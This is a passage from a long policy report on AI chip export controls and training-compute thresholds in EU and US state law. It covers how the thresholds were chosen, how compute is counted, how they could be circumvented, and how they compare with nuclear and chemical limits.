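By 2023 the bureau had learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to many other countries from which chips might be passed on. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

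These measures depend on sellers and officials knowing who the buyer is. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed a case in which smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and elsewhere. That would be about 6,400 chips at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's figures. The case doesn't show how many others went undetected, and chips are much easier to hide than centrifuges or missiles.

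A Chinese company can also use the chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in another country. CSIS reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Renting from a data centre that is not Chinese-owned largely avoided export controls, which had always dealt with goods, software and technology crossing a border. The bureau asked for comments on this in 2023. In 2026 it required H200 exporters to disclose remote users, but only for chips sold under the new policy.

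The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by February 2026, would extend the government's export-control powers to cloud computing. A House committee said the bill clarifies that export law covers renting access to American chips. The bill would let the bureau require licences, but officials would still have to decide which rentals need one.

Tang and Tran report that many proposals would set a threshold for the scale or duration of a rental, so that ordinary customers would be unaffected. A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting a large job among several cloud companies or accounts. Experts they consulted thought that if a job could be spread over about ten clusters of chips, the threshold might have to be ten times lower than the size of job that concerns officials. Cloud companies would also have to compare payment details and the timing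 of use across accounts to find the ones that belong together. These measures would mean more monitoring of researchers and small firms, although some of the experts thought that even a lower threshold would be well above what most of them use.

Closing one route may make another more popular. Tang and Tran expect more pressure to smuggle chips if renting becomes harder. If Chinese companies can buy plenty of H200s, they may have less reason to rent. Chips that report their location could help detect smuggling, and Nvidia has developed software that can identify which country some of its newest chips are in. Early versions of such systems are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, so a chip near a border might appear to have crossed it. Tang and Tran's experts valued these systems mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate.

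### Whether the limits slowed Chinese AI

In *H200*, Lewis argues that the chip limits will fail as the MTOPS limits did, because they need constant updating and buyers can combine weaker chips. He says the MTOPS limits encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he now ranks third in the world by production. He expects the new controls to also strengthen China's chip and AI industries.

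Lewis is right about the updating, since the limits on AI chips needed a major revision after one year. His ranking is weaker evidence because it counts all chips, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines. In early 2025 CSIS judged that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was still one or two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing. China had long-standing policies to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, so some of the investment that Lewis attributes to the controls would have happened without them.

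DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, then among the best in the world, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and the chip was legal to sell to China until the October 2023 revision. DeepSeek's result shows that the H800's slower link did not stop skilled engineers, which supports the bureau's decision to abandon that parameter, but it does not test the later limits. People on both sides of the debate over the controls cite DeepSeek. Critics took its result as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

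There is better evidence that the limits reduced China's supply of chips. According to Tang and Tran, the 2026 rule would let China buy more than twice as many H200s as the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. A country with enough computing power of its own would have had little use for them. US restrictions on the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips also contribute to the shortage, but without the performance limits, Chinese companies could have bought the chips that their own industry could not make.

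It is harder to say how much difference this made to the models. A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, write more efficient software or rent computers abroad, and a good model may be due more to the developer's engineers than to its number of chips. The effect on how many people and organisations can use a model is probably larger, because each additional user needs more computing. CSIS thought in early 2025 that China's main bottlenecks were in running and deploying models. For more than a year, the H20 was the best chip that Nvidia could freely sell there, and it was suited to that work.

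The Chinese government has also begun to restrict imports, which makes the effect of the American limits still harder to measure. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese ones, and that it told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. If China ends up buying far fewer than a million H200s, the sales figures alone will not show which government was responsible.

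## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Export limits on chips restrict who can buy fast hardware. Laws on AI models instead apply according to how many operations a developer uses to train a single model. An American executive order set the first training-compute threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU had already enacted its own threshold, and California, New York and Illinois have since followed.

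None of the rules in the table bans large models. A developer whose model is above the threshold has to meet reporting, testing or publication requirements or, under the withdrawn export control, apply for a licence to send the model abroad.

| Rule | Training compute | What crossing the threshold triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks and report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
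| US Executive Order 14110 | over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export control on model weights | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | An export licence | Withdrawn in May 2025 with the rest of the diffusion rule |
| California SB 53 | over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Public reports and incident reports, with more duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | In force |
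| New York RAISE Act | as in California | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | as in California | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted in 2026, with audits from January 2028 |

### The European presumption

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators would find that hard to establish for every new model, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they fall into this "systemic risk" category.

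In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, since they budget their computing well in advance. Once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot seek exemption on the grounds that it has made a powerful model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to comply with the duties.

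The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This resembles a catch-all control in export law. The Act has procedures for both harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it, but each procedure depends on someone making a case about a particular model.

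The presumption should become easier to rebut over time. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve, while the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold stays fixed until someone amends it. A small developer that crosses the threshold in 2027 with an unremarkable model would have a good argument against the presumption.

### The American thresholds

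Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. The order did not require security measures or tests, but Heim and Koessler point out that the reporting duty pushed companies towards both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

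California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill covered models whose training both used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had a computing cost above $100 million. The governor vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which dropped the cost test and added a test based on the developer's revenue.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law from a database of AI legislation, lists different duties for the two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that, together with its affiliates,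 had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Revenue is a rough measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and little revenue could train a model as capable as the market leader's and remain in the lighter tier. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opposition to the bill, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Lawmakers acknowledged in the law's preamble that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

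New York adopted the same thresholds as California, but only after amending its law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the state's bill originally covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, much like California's vetoed bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had complained it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments adopted California's definition of the models covered.

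Illinois copied California's tiers in 2026 and restored the audits that California had dropped. Large developers must have their compliance independently audited every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based, so in practice they cover every major developer.

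### Where the numbers came from

Neither the White House nor the EU's legislators appear to have published a calculation that links 10<sup>26</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> to a level of danger. Nobody had an equivalent of the casualty estimates behind the toxin limits. The thresholds make more sense when compared with the largest models of the time.

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the most advanced models at the time between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Inflection-2 was the only model on the European market with an officially reported figure above 10<sup>25</sup>. Outside estimates also placed GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and perhaps a handful of other models on that market above 10<sup>25</sup>. No developer had officially reported a model above 10<sup>26</sup>.

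The EU therefore set its threshold at the lower end of the existing frontier models, and the United States set its threshold above all of them. A threshold above all existing models gives a government early notice of the next generation and burdens nobody at first. One that also covers current models lets the government check what companies already claim about them. The training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold difference between the two thresholds equaled about 20 months of growth.

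Cost may also have mattered. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $7 million, and for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> about $70 million, assuming optimistic chip-rental prices. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note by Harned, cites similar estimates from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of $7–10 million and $70–100 million, respectively. The $100 million test in the vetoed Californian bill was at the top of Clark's range for 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

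The executive order's lower threshold for biological models, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, also came without a published derivation. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a lower threshold was reasonable in principle. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for these tools, whose abilities depend more on data quality. They also worry that too many people could afford to reach such a low threshold. Their price for 10<sup>25</sup> operations implies a cost of about $70,000 for 10<sup>23</sup>. By an outside estimate, one existing model had already crossed the threshold.

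The European Commission did explain how it chose a different threshold, also 10<sup>23</sup>, which it uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose and therefore has to meet the AI Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should qualify. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

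The consultation draft had suggested 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that some of the draft's example models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. Like the American limits on computers and chips, this threshold is based on existing products, but that matters less here because it only has to sort models by type and the Commission allows exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

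### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text divided into tokens. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the models in the Commission's sample had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (3.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The formula assumes every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so their developers have to count the operations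 actually performed.

A developer can instead start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so 5,000 of them running at half that speed for 47 days perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length, whereas the American chip rules give an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

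The developer may use any method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. For the hypothetical model at 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an honest estimate of 9.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> would fall within that margin and leave the developer with no duty to notify anyone. Heim and Koessler think these details hardly matter because training compute grows so quickly. They are right about the leading companies, whose next models will be far above the threshold, but a smaller company that trains one model near the threshold could stay on either side of it for years.

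Regulators rely on developers for all these figures. The European Commission asks developers to give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they calculated it. The reports that California requires with each new model need not state training compute. Readers therefore cannot use them to check how far a model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup>, or whether a developer that published no report should have published one. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This would work for developers that rent their chips, but some of the largest run their own data centres.

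### Later training and combined models

The EU and California both count training done after the first large run, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, toward a model's total training compute. In the EU, the developer must also count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Testing the finished model does not count, nor do failed experiments that taught the staff something.

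Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers may also fine-tune the same model many times, which would require measuring it repeatedly. The recommendation suited the models of 2024, but it would leave out more of the total as developers devote more computing to later stages of training.

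Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that means more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

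The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would trigger the presumption if a single company had done all the work. But neither company has to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> and the second added less than a third. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could still designate the resulting model if it knew the model existed.

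Harned describes other ways in which developers might get capable models with less countable compute:

- Distillation uses the output of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. A company could train a teacher above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, never offer it in the EU, and sell only the student there.
- Merging combines the weights of several existing models into one.
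- A "mixture of agents" passes each question through several separate models, which improve on one another's answers. Researchers combined six freely available models in this way and beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on a common test.

The Commission's guidelines, published after Harned's note, count a merged model's training compute as the sum of the compute used to train all the models that went into it. They leave the distillation route largely open. The compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data counts towards the student's total, but the much larger amount used to train the teacher does not. This has some justification, because otherwise every student's total would include its teacher's, however little the student had learned from it. But a distilled model's total can still greatly understate the compute behind its abilities.

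The guidelines have no special rule for mixtures of agents, and adding up the models' training compute would be difficult because anyone can connect them after release. However, the test in question measures how highly an automated judge rates a system's answers, so a high score is weak evidence that six modest models together could do something dangerous that none could do alone.

### How many models are above the thresholds

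By mid-2026 a handful of models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many of the "frontier" models under the three state laws would be well behind the actual frontier. Regulators' work might grow more slowly than the number of models, since many duties fall on companies and one company can have a dozen models.

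No clear case has come to light of a developer keeping a model's training compute below 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations to avoid the rules. The largest developers have little to gain from doing so, because they need the compute to compete, and a large company that already has a model above 10<sup>26</sup> must publish its safety plan in California anyway. A smaller company with about $10 million to spend on a training run has more reason to stop just short of 10<sup>25</sup>, since it might avoid the EU's heavier duties altogether.

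Even if many models fell just below 10<sup>25</sup>, their developers might have run out of money at that point. The 30 percent margin would make such a cluster harder to interpret, because a developer could get below the threshold by choosing the lower of two defensible estimates. A proper test for bunching would need figures from someone other than the developers.

### Whether compute is a good first filter

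Heim and Koessler base their case on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors tend to fall steadily as training compute rises. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, either because people misuse them or because more people depend on them when they fail. All three relationships are loose, as they admit, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

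Defenders of training-compute thresholds argue mainly that a first filter has to work early and cheaply. The number of users might be a better measure of a model's impact, but nobody knows it before release. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they can't be run until the model is built. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower a score without making the model much weaker, but cutting training compute while using the same methods would normally produce a worse model.

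*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion and insists that there must be a way to update the threshold. It also suggests that even where no threshold applies, a court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm could treat the amount of training compute as part of the evidence.

Hooker doubts that training compute predicts a model's abilities or risks well enough to serve as a legal threshold, and she expects any fixed number to go out of date quickly. Two OpenAI models from 2025 support her doubt about abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimated that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, released several months earlier. GPT-5 was generally more capable, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

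Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give thresholds, which is only to select models for a closer look. They expect the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A biased hiring program, for example, can do harm at any size, and the AI Act regulates such programs by their use.

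Like any screening threshold, a compute threshold does not catch dangerous models below it. The EU can still designate such a model, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision, and the committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against the American state laws than against the European one. The state laws also require less, mostly disclosure, so a badly placed threshold burdens companies less, but the public still learns nothing about the models it misses.

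### Changing the numbers

It is not obvious whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower them, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. But experience may show that models at a given level pose little risk, which would be a reason to raise the thresholds. Falling prices would be another, because they bring smaller companies above a fixed threshold. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would have cost roughly half as much in 2026.

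The EU has the quickest procedure on paper. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is a regulation it adopts under powers granted by the main law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block such an act. The Commission can also add other criteria, such as scores on standard tests. The AI Act requires it to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, but sets no timetable. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> in April 2026.

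California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Under the AGORA text, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first two criteria well and could meet the third reasonably well, which favours keeping it even if better measures of danger appear.

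The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to adopt them. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power along with the audits. In New York and Illinois, changing a number in the statute would ordinarily take a new law too. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and might be able to clarify how developers should count, but an agency usually cannot replace a figure that the legislature wrote.

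The revoked executive order was more flexible because it required the Commerce Secretary to update its technical conditions regularly, without legislative approval. The next president also didn't need legislative approval to abolish the scheme, which he did on his first day.

New York made the clearest revision of 2026 when it dropped its $100 million cost test nine months before the law was due to take effect, but it kept the compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Three states now use that number, so if one of them changes it, developers will have a second definition to follow. California's department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, and must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow.

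## How compute differs from uranium, chemicals and missiles

A pound of ammonia will be as poisonous in ten years as it is today, but regulators cannot assume that 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute will pose the same danger in ten years as they do now. Uranium, chemicals and missiles also stay where their owners put them, and inspectors can weigh or measure them. Training compute shares some of these properties and lacks others, and the dispute over whether nuclear rules are a good model for AI is largely about which properties matter.

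### What physics settles

Nobody can calculate what a given amount of training compute will make possible in the way that experts can for uranium, toxins and missiles. Uranium at low enough enrichment cannot make a practical weapon in any quantity, and above that level weapons scientists can calculate how the quantity needed falls as enrichment rises. Toxicologists can estimate how many people a milligram of botulinum neurotoxin could poison, and engineers can work out how far a missile will fly with a lighter warhead. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI training, Barnett (2026) writes that nobody knows what an AI system will be able to do before developers train it. Governments may therefore find out which level of compute is dangerous only after someone has passed it.

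The closest thing to a natural boundary is the sudden appearance of some abilities. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. But the amount of compute at which abilities appeared varied by ability and by model. Some researchers think the jumps come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show no progress until the model gets them exactly right. Whether or not they are right, the jumps don't establish an amount of compute at which models in general become dangerous.

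The physical thresholds also depend on considerations other than physics, however. Hafstad's 20 percent was a concession to reactor performance, the IAEA keeps its plutonium figure partly because of the cost of inspections, and the payload limit for missiles began as one laboratory employee's forecast. Legislators seem to have taken the figure of 10<sup>25</sup> from the largest models of the day, which looks less peculiar in light of these precedents.

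But Hafstad knew roughly what he was giving up, because Los Alamos had told him which level was safe. Seventy years later, specialists can still use the same physics to debate whether the enrichment limit should be 12 percent or 20. A legislator who prefers a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> can say which companies each would cover and what compliance would cost them, but not how much extra danger the higher threshold would allow. Tests of finished models could gradually provide some evidence of that danger, since testing a model is far easier than testing a bomb, but the results would hold only for models built by similar methods.

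### How quickly the number goes stale

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Researchers express this as a yearly factor. If the factor is *r*, the compute needed after *t* years is the original amount divided by *r*<sup>*t*</sup>, and a tenfold fall takes

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *r*

years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found, from more than 200 test results between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which later writers round to 3. At a factor of 3, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>25</sup> after about 2.1 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the factor at 6, which shortens the wait to about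 1.3 years. A developer could then match the original model with a tenth of the compute and have no obligations under the three American state laws.

Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review. At that rate, it grows about 29-fold in 2.1 years. A threshold left at 10<sup>26</sup> would by then cover some models far behind the leaders and miss new ones as capable as those it was written to cover.

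These rates are uncertain. To get their factor of 6, Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much ability rises with compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with only four models, and attributed the rest of the industry's improvement to better methods. One family implied a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and their full range is 1 to 50. The safety report's range of 2 to 6 is probably not independent evidence, because the report cites a 2024 study and the range closely matches the margin of error in the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues.

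In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, gives his own best guess as 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He reports published estimates from about 1.1 to 300. He also concedes that his 2024 paper treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any date, and that correcting this might reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

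MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how little compute followers need to reproduce an ability that the leaders already have. For each level of ability, its author drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The weighted average of the slopes implied that the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 per year, while the median implied a factor of 16. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy, the author prefers the median because a few unusual models affect it less. Few models went into these lines, but this is the right question for a threshold because followers are the developers most likely to stay just under it.

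At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of only 1.6 when training data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, though this measures the efficiency of using models more than of training them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to become 10<sup>25</sup> |
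|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models on a combined scale | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | all gains in training, as a best guess | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | followers catching up, expected rate | 20 | 9 months |
| MIRI | followers catching up, highest estimate | 60 | 7 months |

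Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements saved less than a factor of ten, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. According to Ho's summary of the experiments, the saving was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

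Developers switched to the Transformer years ago, so they can't make that saving again. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the compute needed for today's abilities may fall more slowly than historical rates imply. But their experiments stopped below 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and they extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the models of 2023. Ho adds that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

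Physical thresholds also go out of date as people learn more. In 1994 Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut its plutonium figure from 8 kilograms to 1, a radical proposal for a number that had not changed in decades. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a compute threshold would need an eightfold cut every 23 months to keep covering the same abilities. Even at Gundlach's figure of 1.6 times a year, the threshold would go out of date about as fast as the National Research Council expected a fixed encryption key to lose its protection, and the American key-length limits lasted less than a decade.

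A given ability may also become less dangerous over time. Heim and Koessler note that the risk depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has adapted. A model that can find software flaws is less of a threat if software companies have already used AI to find and fix them. This weakens the case for lowering the threshold every year, but nobody has measured adaptation even as roughly as efficiency.

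### Copies

If thieves take 5 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the owner can discover the loss by weighing what is left. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so there is no missing quantity to detect. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly released models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

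Using a model also takes far less hardware than making it. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which defends controls on chips, concedes that releasing a model's weights has no obvious nuclear equivalent. Once the weights are public, a person with moderate expertise can skip the expensive training. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models that spread cheaply after release.

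One developer crossing a compute threshold can therefore have effects everywhere. If that developer trains a dangerous model and publishes it, others can copy it, so it hardly matters that they stayed below the threshold themselves. Uranium is different because a country that enriches 25 kilograms of uranium-235 does not give its neighbours the same amount. Pathogens are a closer comparison because they multiply, which is why the American select agent rules exempt no quantity of them.

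Getting rid of a model is harder too. Iran gave up more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium by sending it to Russia, but a government that hands over or deletes a model cannot show that it kept no copy. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He adds that a developer could smuggle out its own model much more easily than an outsider could steal it. This is his main reason for wanting to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, which would require a ban at the threshold, not just a reporting requirement.

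The contrast with nuclear weapons is incomplete, because spies can copy a bomb design too. Nuclear thresholds apply to the material because a thief with a stolen design still needs uranium. Someone who copies a model likewise still needs chips to run it. A few chips can serve only a few users, and serving millions takes a data centre that is hard to hide. The need for chips therefore offers more protection against fraud aimed at a whole country, which takes a great deal of computing, than against someone seeking help with one weapon, who may need very little.

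### Gains after the count

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could perform like one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They suggest that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin. They did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

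They wrote this in 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the abilities of leading models had been rising almost twice as fast since about April 2024, and that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Reasoning models cannot fully explain the faster progress, because its estimated start was some months before the first of them was released. Still, the margin looks less generous now than it did in early 2024.

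Distillation can cut the compute count even further. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the teacher's compute budget. At the same ratio, the student of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need only 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well under the European threshold. But DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and a student may need a much larger share of its teacher's compute to keep the broad abilities that worry regulators.

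Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. The threshold does not count this compute, which for a popular model can eventually exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Barnett finds this somewhat reassuring, because if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time, the user needs a large data centre, which governments could monitor.

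Training a released model further resembles enriching uranium further in one respect. A state that buys uranium enriched to just under 20 percent has about nine-tenths of the work towards weapon grade already done, and a company that downloads a released model has most of the training already done. In both cases, a rule about what is bought or downloaded can fail to cover what the recipient does with it next.

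Enriching uranium further changes the number that the rule measures. Inspectors who sampled Iran's stock before and after April 2021 could see the enrichment level rise from 20 percent to 60. Nobody can determine a model's training compute by examining its weights, so the main evidence for it is the developer's records. Enrichment also uses up material, and engineers can calculate how much work remains at any point. Improving a model uses up none of it, and a technique that researchers invent next year can improve every copy of a model released this year.

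### Checking a declared figure

IAEA inspectors check a plant's accounts against the material itself. They weigh it, analyse samples and seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. The accounts of large plutonium plants never balance exactly, but inspectors can still compare them with a physical stock. AI regulators have only the developer's own estimate of the FLOP it used, plus whatever a cloud company could confirm about the use of its chips.

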